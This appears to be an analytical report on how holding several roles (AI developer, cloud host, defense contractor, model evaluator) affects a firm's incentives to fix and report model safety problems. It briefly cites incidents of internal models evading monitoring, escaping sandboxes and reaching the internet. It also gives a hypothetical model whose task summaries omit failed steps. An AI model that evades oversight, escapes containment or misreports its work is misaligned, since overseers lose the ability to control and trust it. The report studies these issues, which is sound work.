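# Safety incentives when one firm is AI developer, cloud host, defense contractor and model evaluator

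## The four roles and the two decisions at stake

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It writes, answers questions, programs computers and, increasingly, carries out long tasks with little supervision. Putting such a model into use involves training it, supplying the data centers full of computers it needs, selling it, sometimes to armed forces, and testing it for danger. Separate organizations could do each of these jobs, but a few large firms now do several of them. Anyone who has to rely on those firms has reason to ask what one of them will do after it finds a safety problem in a model.

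After any such finding, the firm decides whether to fix the problem and whether to report it. Fixing means removing or reducing the problem, or holding the model back until that work is complete. Reporting means telling someone outside the firm who can act on the information, such as a regulator or a customer. A firm can easily do one without the other, by repairing a fault and never mentioning it or by announcing a fault and releasing the model anyway.

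### Who does what, and who pays

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the most capable level. Its income comes from subscriptions, licenses, and businesses that pay by volume to query the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Investors supply a good deal more. No one is better placed than the developer to know a model's faults, because it holds the weights (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model puts out), the training data and the results of its internal tests. Its staff also use unreleased models in their own work, where some faults first appear. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite recent incidents in which internal models evaded monitoring, escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and reached the open internet.

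A cloud host rents out servers with specialized AI chips and provides the networks, cooling and power that keep them running. Developers use these servers to train their models and to run them for customers. Hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to a catalog of models through their cloud platforms, so a business can use a model without dealing with the firm that trained it.

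Money can flow both ways between host and developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, obtained internal documents on three large partnerships between hosts and developers. According to its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the hosts took significant stakes in the developers and rights to some of their revenue, and the developers committed to spend a large part of the investment on the hosts' cloud services. Depending on the deal, the hosts could also see model specifications, development methods, the processes for testing and deploying a model, and figures on its performance. The companies' submissions stop in September 2024, however, and these partnerships were unusually close. A host that only rents servers to a developer probably learns far less about what the developer's model gets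 wrong.

A defense contractor sells to the military, which pays under a contract, often in installments as the work progresses. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that four developers would help the US Department of Defense build AI workflows for key national security missions. This requires working more closely with the military than delivering a piece of software does, so a contractor can learn how a model fails on tasks that no public test includes. Outsiders can expect to hear little about these failures, since *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on contract records that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

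A model evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving its users. The evaluator can be a team at the developer or an outside organization. In-house testers can, in principle, see nearly everything. Outsiders have mostly had to send queries through an API, which shows how the model answers but not how the firm monitors or contains it. This began to change in 2026. The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) placed one staff member at the developer Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models there had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and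 colleagues note that the two groups could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

Outside testing can still depend on the developer's goodwill. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), it typically happens when a developer opts in, or commissions and pays for the work. The developer controls the terms in both cases.

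A cloud host that tests a model has different powers and incentives depending on whether it developed the model or only resells it. If the host trained the model, it has the weights and training records and can retrain it, but a bad result means lost sales and the expense of fixing the model. If the host only resells the model, it may know little more about it than any other customer. It can warn buyers, drop the model from its catalog or add a content filter, but only the developer can change the model itself. A bad result costs the reseller its share of the model's revenue, but might help it if it also sells a competing model of its own. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought it obvious that one organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. A host that evaluates its tenants' models comes close to doing that.

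### One firm, several roles

Vertical integration means that one firm controls successive stages of production. In the textbook case, it owns the whole chain, from raw materials to delivery, and becomes a monopoly. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, use a looser definition that fits AI better, in which a firm runs its whole chain but competes with a few others that may do the same, as American carmakers did in the mid-20th century. In AI, the chain runs from data centers through models to the products people use. Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that integration can cut transaction costs and deliver a coherent service, but a customer who has adapted data, security and staff skills to one firm's products may find it expensive to leave.

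Hosting and developing are stages in that chain, but defense contracting and evaluation don't quite fit, because the military is a customer and evaluation is more a check on the product than a step in making it. This report therefore uses "integrated firm" more broadly, to mean any firm that holds several of the four roles.

There are reasonable arguments for opposite views of how such a firm would respond when something goes wrong, and Hopkins and colleagues use one hypothetical hospital to make both. The hospital uses one AI model to turn doctors' speech into notes and another to estimate, from patients' records, who is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the speech model overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The resulting small errors in the notes cause the sepsis model to misjudge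 some patients, and doctors respond too slowly to high-risk cases. If separate companies own the two models, the sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists. If one firm owns everything, it can test updates before release and repair both models without asking anyone's permission. It also has an incentive to do so because it bears the cost of both the failure and the fix. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model that covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. In that model, a separate upstream developer may underinvest in safety because it does not capture the full benefit.

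If the hospital asks what happened, the integrated firm can blame the way the hospital set up the product, and hardly anyone else can see enough to contradict it. The hospital cannot easily reject only the faulty component, and switching suppliers is slow and costly. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a provider in this position has little incentive to admit fault or offer compensation, and that it will decide what to repair, and when, based on its own business goals.

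This is a thought experiment, with no data on how real firms behaved. It suggests that the two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about fixing problems and the other is mostly about reporting them, and the same firm might fix problems well but be bad at admitting them.

### Bias without lying

A person has a conflict of interest when they must judge impartially but gain from one answer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which gives a widely used account from medicine, distinguishes a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research, from secondary interests, such as money or promotion. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgments about the primary one. For someone who tests AI models, the primary interest is assessing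 the danger accurately, and the secondary interests include the employer's sales and the release date.

On this account, a conflict of interest arises from a person's situation and exists even if the person never gives in to it, so identifying one is not a criticism of anyone's character. People who are told they have a conflict tend to object that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. The National Academies reply that many of the people who depend on a professional's decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and that those who can may not be able to do so until after the damage is done. This reply seems to apply especially to a model whose weights and test logs are held by one company.

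A tester with a conflict of interest may well misreport results knowingly, but experiments suggest that the conflict can also bias the tester's judgment, which is harder to detect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave about 130 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases on which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company under examination had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, even though nobody's fee depended on the answer and no real client would receive it.

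A further experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside. Paid volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then estimated its value. Only the experimenters would see these estimates, and the volunteers earned extra for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but they averaged $4.2 million below the experts. The side an agent represented made a significant difference to the private estimates, while being paid a flat fee or standing to gain from the deal did not.

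This is limited evidence, because the volunteers were mostly in their twenties and not professionals, the gap among the real auditors is modest, and valuing a company differs from testing a model. But if the finding also applies to model testing, taking away a tester's bonus would not be enough to make the tester impartial.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the slow version of this process moral seduction. Pressure to slant a conclusion builds gradually, and most professionals never notice it and sincerely regard outsiders' worries as overblown. The article also gives the best opposing argument, that people with a stake in a matter often know the most about it. Many in and around accounting have argued that a firm with deep consulting ties to a client is better equipped to audit that client's complicated books. Integrated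 firms can make a similar argument about their models, with some justification, because their own staff see more than any outsider.

### From the tester's desk to the two decisions

Firm A, an invented company with invented numbers, illustrates how a finding travels. It holds all four roles: it trains a frontier model, rents out cloud computers, has a military contract and tests its own models. Before a planned release, one of its testers gives the new model a long task and compares the model's closing summary with the log of what it did. The summary omits two steps that failed. The tester tries more tasks and finds that most summaries are accurate, but the model occasionally omits a failed step again.

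The tester writes this up, and a team lead then has to decide whether it is a safety problem or an ordinary bug. Others have to estimate how often it happens and how bad the consequences could be. Their answers can drift even if they are all honest, because each question is a close call, like the ones the auditors faced, and everybody involved knows the release date. Eventually the finding reaches the executives who decide whether to fix the problem and who can hold back a release. They are also responsible for the model's sales, the cloud business and the defense contract.

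Escalating the finding within the firm does not settle whether to report it outside. Charnock and colleagues discuss three places an evaluator working inside a developer might take a serious concern, namely a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board of directors, or a government body. Only the government body is clearly outside the firm. Firm A could also report the finding to its military customer and to the businesses that plan to run the model on its cloud. They might well want to know that a model's account of its own work is not always complete.

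These are the facts in front of Firm A's executives:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of the fix | $60 million |
| Delay to the release while the fix is under way | six weeks |
| Model sales lost for each week of delay | $20 million |
| Cloud sales lost for each week of delay | $10 million |
| Defense milestone payment lost because of the delay | $40 million |
| Chance of an accident if the firm releases the model without the fix | 10% |
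| Harm that such an accident would do | $5 billion |

A milestone payment is due when a contractor delivers an agreed piece of work by an agreed date. In the example, the 10% is the true figure, but a real firm would have only an estimate, made by people with reasons to hope for a lower one. The $5 billion is the harm to everybody, including customers and bystanders. The table does not show how much of that harm would fall on Firm A itself.

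## Mapping a firm's roles, owners and paymasters

Firm A's executives know which businesses they run and who pays for each one, but anyone judging a real firm has to work this out from documents that companies and agencies publish for other purposes, such as selling shares or advertising a product. The result is a map of the firm's roles and of the money and promises that connect it to other firms. The map shows who would lose money if the firm delayed a model or published bad news about one, but readers can't use it to predict what the firm will do about a safety problem.

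### Drawing the map

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a network of organizations. An arrow runs from one organization to another when the first supplies something the second uses, such as chips, computing power or a model. When a cloud host has invested in its tenant, the arrows form a loop, and neither firm is simply the other's supplier.

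Their software starts from 36 model developers, runs Google searches month by month from November 2022, and uses a language model to extract relationships from the pages it finds. By October 2026 it had gathered more than 13,000 documents covering about 9,700 organizations. Anyone can search the dataset and trace each relationship to its source. But it misses private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large developers where the search began. Many of the documents are press releases and company blogs, which tend to leave out awkward details. For judging one firm, the dataset is more useful for finding sources than as evidence in itself.

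Securities filings are the best evidence about money. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), often with its main contracts attached. It later files quarterly reports (10-Qs) and notices of major events (8-Ks). Public contract records show which agencies pay a firm, at least for unclassified work. A host's model catalog shows which developers' models the host resells, and therefore whose faults it might have to judge. A developer's safety framework, in which it commits to test its models for certain dangers, shows what it examines in-house and sometimes who decides on a release. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published such a framework.

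For each connection between two firms, it is worth recording:

- what share of the other firm each one owns, and whether the shares carry votes
- how much of each firm's revenue comes from the other
- how much computing the developer has promised to buy, and whether it can cancel
- any exclusive rights
- what confidential information passes between them.

Ownership and revenue indicate how much one firm would lose from bad news about the other. Cancellation terms help show what a delay would cost. Access to information determines whether a partner could know about a problem. Every entry needs a date because the terms change quickly. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, for example, was about $114.5 billion in its October 2026 filing and $121.3 billion a week later.

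### Four firms that hold all four roles

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX each train AI models, rent out computing power, sell to the US military and test their own models. Google is the clearest example. It trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest cloud businesses. It shares a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025, it also received one of the Pentagon's four AI awards, with the others going to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

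Whether Microsoft and Amazon count as frontier developers is debatable. Microsoft trains its own MAI models, and on December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download. Both also have very large contracts with developers they do not own, so a problem in OpenAI's or Anthropic's model could cost them more than a problem in their own.

SpaceX acquired the last of its roles by merger when it absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on February 2, 2026. xAI developed the Grok models, owned two enormous data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, and had bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX was already a rocket and satellite company with a long record of government work. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions flown in 2025. It also runs Starshield, a satellite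 network for US government customers.

SpaceX rents part of Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic, one of Grok's competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips there. The two companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, running into 2029 (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic expected its payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. SpaceX told investors that it can take capacity back for its own projects if it needs to.

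Renting out computing has become a large part of SpaceX's business, though outsiders can't tell exactly how large. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the company's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. The segment combines income from computing leased to Anthropic and Google with income from Grok and X. SpaceX also did not identify its AI customers' industries, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Without a breakdown of the segment's revenue, outsiders can't estimate what SpaceX would lose by holding back a version of Grok.

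The table shows these firms and three others as of December 2026. A defense award shows that the firm had the role on that date but does not prove that the work continues.

| Firm | Developer | Cloud host | Defense contractor | Evaluator | Main ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini | Google Cloud | Cloud contract (2022), AI award (2025) | Own models | Investor in and host to Anthropic; rents from SpaceX |
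| Microsoft | MAI models | Azure | Cloud contract (2022) | Own models | Investor in and host to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amazon | Own models, including Ergo | Amazon Web Services | Cloud contract (2022) | Own models | Investor in and host to Anthropic; host to OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Grok | Leases out Colossus capacity | Launches, Starshield, xAI's AI award (2025) | Own models | Host to Anthropic and Google |
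| OpenAI | GPT models | No, a tenant | AI award (2025) | Own models; announced purchase of Promptfoo | Rents from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Claude | No, a tenant | AI award (2025) | Own models | Rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Meta | Own models | Mainly for its own use | Has offered its Llama models to US agencies since 2024 | Own models; stake in Scale AI | Also rents computing from others |

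Some of these entries may soon change. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. It would become a cloud host only if it rented them out, as xAI's new owner now does.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The ties between hosts and developers matter as much as the roles. The best source on them is still the FTC staff report of January 2025, which drew on documents that the agency can legally demand. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

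Besides shares and a cut of revenue, some hosts had exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to be consulted on certain matters, or possible influence through a board seat. The agreements also left open the possibility of a host buying the whole developer. In return, the developers got discounted computing and access to customers through the hosts' cloud platforms and products.

The developers promised to spend much of the hosts' investment with those same hosts. FTC staff called this circular spending, and it might be a way for hosts to limit their potential losses. The staff also warned that these commitments, together with exclusivity and technical obstacles, could make it harder for a developer to change hosts.

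The partners could place engineers in each other's companies, share training data and design chips together. Hosts could also see a developer's finances, revenue and customer usage, and staff noted that a host might use what it learned to build competing products. A host could therefore know a good deal about a partner's model without having any duty to tell anyone. The staff were studying competition, so they did not examine what a host had done on learning of a dangerous fault. The terms they list may not apply to all three partnerships.

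The amounts of money in the study now look small.

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | About 27% of OpenAI, which Microsoft valued at roughly $135 billion in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | Bought about $5 billion more in shares under an April 2026 agreement; carried its whole position at $238.7 billion on September 30, 2026 |
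| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | Bought about $10 billion more in shares under a March 2026 agreement; has not disclosed what its position is worth |

The middle column shows money paid or pledged. The large figures on the right are estimates of what the holdings were worth, and they are mostly unrealized gains. A host with gains like these could lose much more from a fall in its partner's value than it invested.

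### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's contracts are hard to study because it has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in OpenAI contracts for computing power. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, and $250 billion is from a contract with Microsoft that OpenAI agreed to in its October 2025 restructuring. The tracker also lists $248 billion in contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic together have with Amazon. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves roughly $138 billion for OpenAI.

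These figures are contracts at face value, including some upper limits that OpenAI may never reach, so they aren't a forecast of spending. They do suggest that OpenAI no longer relies on Microsoft alone. Most of the total has no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't work out what OpenAI would still owe if it slowed down. The Microsoft terms may also have changed since October 2025, and any change becomes public only when one of the two companies announces it or Microsoft includes it in a filing.

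Anthropic has been easier to study since it filed to go public in October 2026. Its main computing contracts are listed below. The minimums come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which took them from the amended November filing, and the other terms come from Zinner.

| Host | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
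| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above for Microsoft; can also cancel parts that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the three minimums in its long contracts, $276.2 billion in all, even if it uses less capacity than it expected. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their deal fairly soon, so Anthropic could also lose some computing capacity at short notice.

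Totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. Forlini's headline in October was up to $567 billion, AIStockWire counted $671.5 billion in mid-November, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $895.4 billion from the amended filing. The totals differ partly because some contracts set a minimum, some set a maximum, and others depend on chips that suppliers have yet to deliver. In October, for example, Anthropic left an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips, due between 2028 and 2031, out of its table of commitments. The minimums are a better guide than any total to the pressure to release a model on time, because Anthropic owes them regardless of its sales.

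Anthropic also receives money from the hosts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in it and buy its models, for their own use or to put in their products. Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing, subject to conditions that include revenue targets, and can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses those targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Amazon also holds older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, it can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

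Amazon's position shows why a map needs to include both cloud spending and ownership. Amazon carries its holding in Anthropic on its books at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would eventually have to write off about $24 billion, or roughly two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. A map that showed Amazon only as Anthropic's cloud host would badly understate its financial stake in good news about Claude.

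Meta is similar in size to the four integrated firms, but it trains models and builds data centers mainly for its own products. It is also a large customer of other firms' data centers, with $65.2 billion of contracts on AIStockWire's list. Since it earns relatively little from renting computers to other developers, it has less reason to be lenient with them. Its most relevant tie is to a company that tests models.

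### How evaluation firms get drawn in

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, reportedly for about $14 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale is best known for supplying human-labeled training data to developers, but it also evaluates models and publishes rankings of them. Its customers included Meta's competitors. Google was reportedly the largest of them at the time, and within days it was said to be planning to take its business elsewhere.

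The shares Meta bought carry no votes, so Scale formally stayed independent. The customers' reported reaction suggests that this did not reassure them much. A company that prepares training data or tests for a developer can learn what the developer is working on and where its models are weak. Customers might worry about that knowledge reaching Meta even if every ranking Scale published remained fair.

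OpenAI took a more direct route in March 2026, when it announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software lets companies attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. Those applications are built with many developers' models, including those of OpenAI's rivals. The purchase could well improve safety, because experienced testers would bring their tools to OpenAI and work with the people who can change its models. Promptfoo's core software is also open source, so users can inspect the tests and notice if they start to favor one supplier. Users have less protection against subtler changes, such as OpenAI's models getting new tests later than other models do.

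Both deals show that an evaluator's independence can change suddenly while its name and methods stay the same, though neither proves that anyone altered a result. A buyer who relies on an outside test should therefore check who owned the tester on the date of the test, who its largest customers were, and whether any of them competes with the firm whose model it tested. Public datasets are of limited help. Cen and colleagues began their search with developers, so their data may well omit an evaluator's ties to smaller customers.

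### What stays hidden

Anthropic is now among the better documented AI developers, but much about its partners remains obscure. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with all of its partners' 2026 SEC filings and found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Each side named the other in only four. Anthropic alone named the partner in eight, the partner alone named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

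Companies don't always name Anthropic in their disclosures. SpaceX named it in its prospectus but called it "Customer B" in a quarterly report. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers only to "a private company." Other deals are disclosed where few people would look. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced a contract reported at $6.8 billion to a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave, which had not mentioned the contract in any of its SEC filings.

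Size seems to explain some of this. In the seven supply deals that Cape Fear Advisors could compare, every partner for which a year of Anthropic's business equaled 39% or more of revenue named Anthropic somewhere. Alphabet (about 4%) and Microsoft (about 2%) did not, but Amazon (1.5%) did. Seven deals are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes integrated firms harder to map, because the largest hosts can treat a contract worth tens of billions of dollars as minor even when it is vital to the developer.

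Published contracts also have gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's first filing and found that the company had redacted chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's. US rules let companies redact information they consider confidential and not material to investors. But the revenue targets would show how far Anthropic's sales could fall, for instance after a delayed release, before Google could withhold money.

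Documents for investors also contain little about who is told about a safety problem. A filing may list the price of a computing contract but not whether the host receives test results. To find that out, an outsider usually needs the contract itself, a leak, or an investigation by an agency with powers like the FTC's.

### Where a map misleads

Amazon and Google have small stakes in Anthropic, which look like weak ties on a map. Amazon has agreed to cap its ownership at 12% and Google at 14.99%, although each can waive its own cap. Their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A map showing only voting power would therefore have no line from either host to Anthropic's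 decisions.

The contracts may nevertheless limit Anthropic more than full ownership would. If Anthropic held back a model for several months and its revenue dropped, it would still owe the minimum payments, and Google might be able to defer financing just when Anthropic needed it. Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could delay Gemini without breaking a contract with an outside provider. Alphabet would lose sales, but it could accept the loss and use the chips for something else.

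This comparison is limited because an owner can replace a laboratory's leaders or order them to release a model, which a shareholder without votes cannot do. The financial pressure on Anthropic may also be slight for now, since the company told investors it had historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, and it had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June 2026. A slump in sales would be a better test of how much the contracts constrain the company.

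The ownership caps are also misleading because the 12% limit restricts Amazon's ownership but not its financial interest. When a cap stops Amazon from converting a loan into shares, Amazon keeps the loan as a note, whose value rises and falls with Anthropic's. Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Both figures exceed the $92.5 billion at which Amazon carried its shares.

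A single company name can cover units with different managers, customers and goals. Cen and colleagues list Google AI and DeepMind separately among their starting points, though Alphabet owns both. The people who rent out Google's servers may not know about a fault that DeepMind's testers have found. If so, treating Google as one well-informed actor would overstate both its ability to repair problems across the chain and its ability to hide them. Published accounts seldom show how separate the units are, because a financial segment need not match a team. SpaceX's AI segment, for example, combines the developers of Grok with the business that rents out computing capacity for Claude.

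Separate company names can be just as misleading. Before the mergers, a map would have shown SpaceX, xAI and X as three companies, although Musk controlled them all. He was due to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its share sale in June 2026. He has the power to remove any barriers SpaceX sets up between its model evaluation, cloud hosting and defense staff.

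## Does the firm gain from fixing the problem?

A firm that cares only about money fixes a safety problem when the harm it expects to suffer itself exceeds what the repair and the delay would cost it. As a formula, it fixes when

*s* × *p* × *H* > *F* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance of an accident if the firm does nothing, *H* is the total harm the accident would do, and *s* is the borne share, the fraction of that harm that falls on the firm. *F* is the cost of the repair, and *D* is the income the firm loses by waiting. Executives also care about their own reputations and the people who might get hurt, but the formula shows the direction of their financial incentive.

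### Working the test for Firm A

For Firm A, the expected harm is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. If Firm A were only a developer, it would spend $60 million on the repair and lose $120 million in model sales over the six weeks, a total of $180 million. That is 36% of the expected harm, so Firm A would gain from fixing the problem if it bore more than 36% of the harm.

If Firm A is integrated, fixing the problem also loses it $60 million in cloud sales and the $40 million milestone payment. This raises the total cost of the fix to $280 million, so fixing pays only if Firm A bears more than 56% of the harm. A firm that bore 45% of the harm would fix the problem if it were only a developer, but would release the model unrepaired if it were integrated.

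Integration therefore helps here only if it raises the share of the $5 billion that Firm A bears by more than 20 percentage points, or $1 billion. For that to happen, an accident would have to cost the firm's cloud and defense businesses more than that amount.

If separate companies owned the firm's other businesses, they would still lose money when the developer delayed a release, but the developer would have no reason to count their losses. Integration makes a firm count more of both the harm from an accident and the cost of preventing one. Payments that a firm owes whether or not it releases the model, such as Anthropic's minimum payments to its hosts, are not a cost of delay, though a firm short of cash may be unable to wait.

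The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Case | Borne share needed, developer alone | Borne share needed, integrated firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 36% | 56% |
| Firm puts the chance of an accident at 5% | 72% | 112% |
| Repair removes only 60% of the risk | 60% | 93% |
| Firm rents out idle computers and recovers the lost cloud sales | 36% | 44% |

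The 112% means that the integrated firm would not fix the problem even if it bore all the harm. This could happen if testers and managers persuaded themselves, in good faith, to lower their estimate from 10% to 5%. After the same mistake, the developer alone could still gain from fixing the problem if it bore nearly three-quarters of the harm. When more money depends on the release date, a smaller error of judgment can change the decision.

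### Would an accident hurt the other businesses?

The economic case for integration is that the firm bears some of the losses that an independent developer could leave to others. If Firm A's model caused a serious accident, Firm A itself might lose cloud customers, and the military might not renew its contract. In Hopkins and colleagues' hospital example, the same logic gave the single owner a reason to repair both models.

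Size helps too, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $1.5 billion could bear at most 30% of a $5 billion loss, less than the 36% it would need. A large integrated firm could bear all of it. But this advantage disappears for a catastrophe that does trillions of dollars of harm, since no firm could bear more than a modest part of the loss.

The argument also assumes that customers would leave after an accident. Cloud customers may stay if switching is expensive, even when the same accident would have driven them away from a smaller supplier. Those who abandon the faulty model may choose another from the same host's catalog. If customers dropped Amazon's own model for Claude, for example, Amazon would keep some cloud revenue and its shares in Anthropic might gain value. An accident involving Claude would cost Amazon far more, so the share of an accident's cost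 that Amazon bears depends on whose model is at fault.

Defense work can also either encourage or discourage a fix. The military may punish a contractor for an accident, but that loss is uncertain and may be years away, while a missed milestone costs money this quarter. Fear of losing government business can also discourage a firm from making a repair, as a former employee says happened with a login flaw at Microsoft.

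Nobody outside these firms has good estimates of how much of the harm from an accident each firm would bear. Taking on more roles certainly gives a firm more to lose from a delay, but it is much less certain that the firm's own losses from an accident would grow enough to offset this.

### Tsoy's model of safety investment

Economic models can at least show how the incentives might work. Tsoy considers one provider, which supplies an AI model, and several competing deployers that build products on it. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms act in this order:

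1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, measured by the number of examples it collects for safety training.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, which determines prices.

Only the deployers pay for accidents. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

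*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* is the provider's safety investment and *k* is the deployer's own. The constant *a* covers the costs that more safety data can't reduce, and *b* sets the size of those it can. The learning exponent *β* determines how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. The transferability *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that a provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

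Tsoy solves the model by working backward from the last step. Each deployer has a target for total safety, the level at which one more example costs as much as it saves. If the provider supplies part of that target, the deployer collects that much less. So until the provider's contribution passes the target, more investment by the provider saves the deployers money but doesn't change the final product's safety.

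The provider recovers some of those savings through its fee. Its share depends on its bargaining power, *φ*, and because it never gets the whole saving, it stops too early. When deployers pay by subscription and still collect some data themselves, the provider's investment as a fraction of the amount that would maximize the whole industry's profit is

*φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*))

With bargaining power and transferability both at 0.5, this is 0.5², or a quarter.

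Suppose there are four deployers, and a safety example costs the provider $1 and a deployer $50. The provider collects 2,500 examples, which are worth as much to each deployer as 50 of its own. The industry would do best if the provider collected 10,000, which would be worth as much to each deployer as 100 of its own. The extra 7,500 examples would cost the provider $7,500 and save the four deployers a total of $10,000. But the provider would get only half of that saving, $5,000, through higher fees, so it doesn't collect them. The deployers would be willing to pay for the extra examples as a group, but each negotiates its fee separately.

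Many developers charge businesses by volume. In Tsoy's model, this weakens the provider's incentive to invest in safety a little further. With four deployers whose products are fairly similar (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the provider's investment falls from 25% to about 19% of the level that would be best for the industry. In Tsoy's extension to several competing providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same.

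The deployers err in the other direction, at least from the industry's point of view. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That is a gain for the deployer, but much of it is a loss for the others, so the industry as a whole would prefer less of this competition. With *m* deployers and substitutability *γ*, the ratio of their target to the industry's best target is

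[(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)]^(1/(1+*β*))

With four deployers, substitutability of 0.5 and a learning exponent of 1, the expression in square brackets equals 2, so the deployers' target is √2, or about 1.41, times the level that would maximize industry profit.

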